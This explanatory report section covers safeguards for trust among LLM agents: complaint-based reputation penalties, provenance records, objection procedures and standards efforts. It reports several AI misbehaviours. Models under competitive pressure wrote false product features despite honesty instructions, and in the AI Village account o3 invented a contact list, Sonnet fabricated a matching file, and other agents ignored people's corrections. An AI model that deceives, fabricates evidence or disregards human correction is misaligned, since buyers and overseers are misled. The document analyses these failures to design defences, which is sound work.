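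### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

Many endorsements concern claims that a platform can't check, so it may have to rely on complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem in a simulated market where language models write product listings. Of the features that models under competitive pressure added to their listings, 63% to 80% were false, even when the models were told to be honest.

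Their penalty reduces a seller's reputation, r, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is a level of complaints that the platform does not penalize, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller indicates more deception.

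With the limit τ set at 7.5%, an honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints loses nothing. A seller with a 20% rate is penalized for the 12.5 points above the limit. At the paper's setting of λ = 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with almost no reputation for the same complaints.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties. The penalty alone protected buyers by cutting the liars' sales, but it barely changed how often the models lied. Lying fell substantially only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's prompt after each drop in its score, telling it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. A real platform may not control a seller's prompt.

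The rule also can't detect a liar that stays just under the limit, and it fails when complaints about liars are no more common than mistaken complaints. The models that Yang and colleagues told to exploit the limit exceeded it, though more capable models might not. Yang and colleagues did not test collusion. Fake complaints are a particular danger because the rule's extra severity toward trusted sellers would make them the most rewarding targets. The same risks apply if a platform uses the rule to penalise reviewers for bad endorsements.

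### Recording what an endorsement rests on, and letting it expire

A fabricated list in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, shows why records matter. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025 while four agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

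Using models from different companies did not prevent this. A record of who created the file and from what sources would have shown that the file was not independent evidence. Every endorsement should likewise link to the test output, page or earlier verdict behind it. If someone corrects a page, the system can suspend every endorsement that relies on it until the endorsers check again.

Endorsements should also lapse when the thing they describe changes. An approval of version 1 of an agent is weak evidence about version 2, which may run on another model. An expiry date is simpler for claims about changing facts. Renewal must require a fresh check, because an endorser that repeats its old verdict extends the endorsement without new evidence. Records of misconduct should last longer than praise, or an attacker could wait for them to expire.

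Keeping such records takes storage and repeated work, and agents can invent them. The designer should have software capture test results and retrieved pages directly, instead of asking agents to describe them.

### Letting one good objection overturn a majority

If a majority always wins, a lone agent with proof that the majority is wrong can't correct it. An objection procedure lets any agent stop a decision by submitting something others can check, such as a failing test. A separate process repeats the check, and the result decides the matter regardless of the vote count.

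How persuasive an objector is should not affect how its objection is handled. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, and 24.9% when the peers added a one-line rationale. A dissenter with the right answer reduced that share to 15.3%, while a dissenter with a second wrong answer had no clear effect. It is therefore better to give every agent the means to object when it finds a fault than to assign one agent to object to everything.

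Agents may still not raise objections. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a large gap in authority can stop junior staff from voicing concerns, and that models trained to follow instructions may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request. Yet they also recommend a larger gap in authority for irreversible actions. These actions therefore have the greatest need for a protected way to object and a delay that leaves time to use it.

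The main drawback of letting agents object to approvals is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 approvals are wrong, and agents object to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The system then runs 15 checks to catch six errors, and the other nine are false alarms. If an agent repeatedly files objections that fail, the operator can limit how many it may submit, but should not ignore an objection that comes with a reproducible result.

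### When relying on one source is better

Spreading trust widely is a mistake if one source is much better than the rest. On the Colombian law questions, for example, the best model alone beat a vote of 15 models. A single source is also easier to test thoroughly, and a correction to it reaches everyone who uses it.

When agents rely on a central score, they can all be wrong together without noticing, because they have nothing to compare it with. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to systems with one controlling agent, whose failure could bring down the whole network. In the paper's design, each agent keeps its own estimate of its peers' reliability. This removes the central score, but copies of the same model that see the same evidence may all reach the same bad estimate.

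Relying mainly on one source is justified when it has done best in tests on the kind of question at hand and someone keeps checking it. Few checks are needed. If a source is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A second source that makes different errors is still useful as a reserve, even if its answers are rarely counted.

### Who is setting the rules

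An organisation that runs all its own agents can impose these safeguards itself. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and from open networks with no central authority. The less control any one organisation has over a system, the more the system's safety depends on agreements and public infrastructure.

Work on shared standards is at an early stage. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts an Agent Trust Protocol group that Larry Lewis, now its chair, proposed in June 2026. W3C's *Call for Participation in Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group* (2026) lists plans for secure agent identifiers, a trust-scoring model that uses signed credentials, privacy tools and conformance tests. W3C notes in the call that hosting the group doesn't imply endorsement of the group's work.

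One of those privacy tools gives an agent a different identifier for each party it deals with. This protects the agent's owner from tracking but may also hide that several endorsements come from one agent. A family cap would also need agents to disclose their underlying model, but the W3C's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group* page does not list such disclosure among the planned specifications.

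The draft *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), by Chris Hood of the company Nomotic, sets out trust tiers and a score for an agent's behaviour. The October version is an individual's submission for information only, and it expires in May 2027. In the United States, NIST, the government's standards institute, supports industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Even with these efforts, independence still needs to be measured, because nine copies can all have valid signatures. The repairs proposed for ERC-8004 would show whether a rating refers to a real task, which is a different problem.

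### Redesigning a nine-agent review panel

Suppose nine agents review software patches. Five run on model A, two on B and two on C. They comment in turn in a shared thread, and the system merges any patch that five of them approve.

Of every 1,000 patches, 200 are faulty. Every model that only reads the code misses the same 20 of these, and each model independently misses a fifth of the other 180, or 36. If copies always vote alike, A's five copies decide every case, so the panel approves the 56 faulty patches (28%) that A misses, not counting any further errors caused by conformity.

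The operator could keep seven of the agents and give them different work:

| Agents | Task | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers, one each on A, B and C | Read the code and vote blind | First verdict and reasons |
| Three testers | Run existing tests, write new ones, try unusual inputs | Commands and output |
| One checker | Repeat any failed test in a clean environment | Whether the failure recurs |

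A patch now needs approval from two of the three readers, which reduces the number of faulty patches approved from 56 to about 39. Any test failure that the checker can reproduce blocks a patch, whatever the vote. If the testers find the faults in half of those 39 patches, about 19 remain. If tests also fail by accident on 5% of the 800 sound patches, the checker has to repeat about 60 tests to stop 20 faulty patches.

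The operator can use the money saved on the other two agents to pay engineers to inspect one in 20 merged patches. They would find only about one of the 19 remaining faults, so the operator should also submit patches with known faults and count how many get through. Each agent's record should cover only its own type of work, and an approval should lapse when the patch or the code it depends on changes. After a merge, anyone with a reproducible failure should be able to reopen the decision.

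These figures depend on how many blind spots the models share. If all three readers share blind spots for a fifth of the faulty patches instead of a tenth, and each still misses 28% in total, the vote lets through 44 instead of 39. Testers that expose half of those would reduce the number to 22. An operator who can't adopt the whole redesign should therefore add testers before readers.
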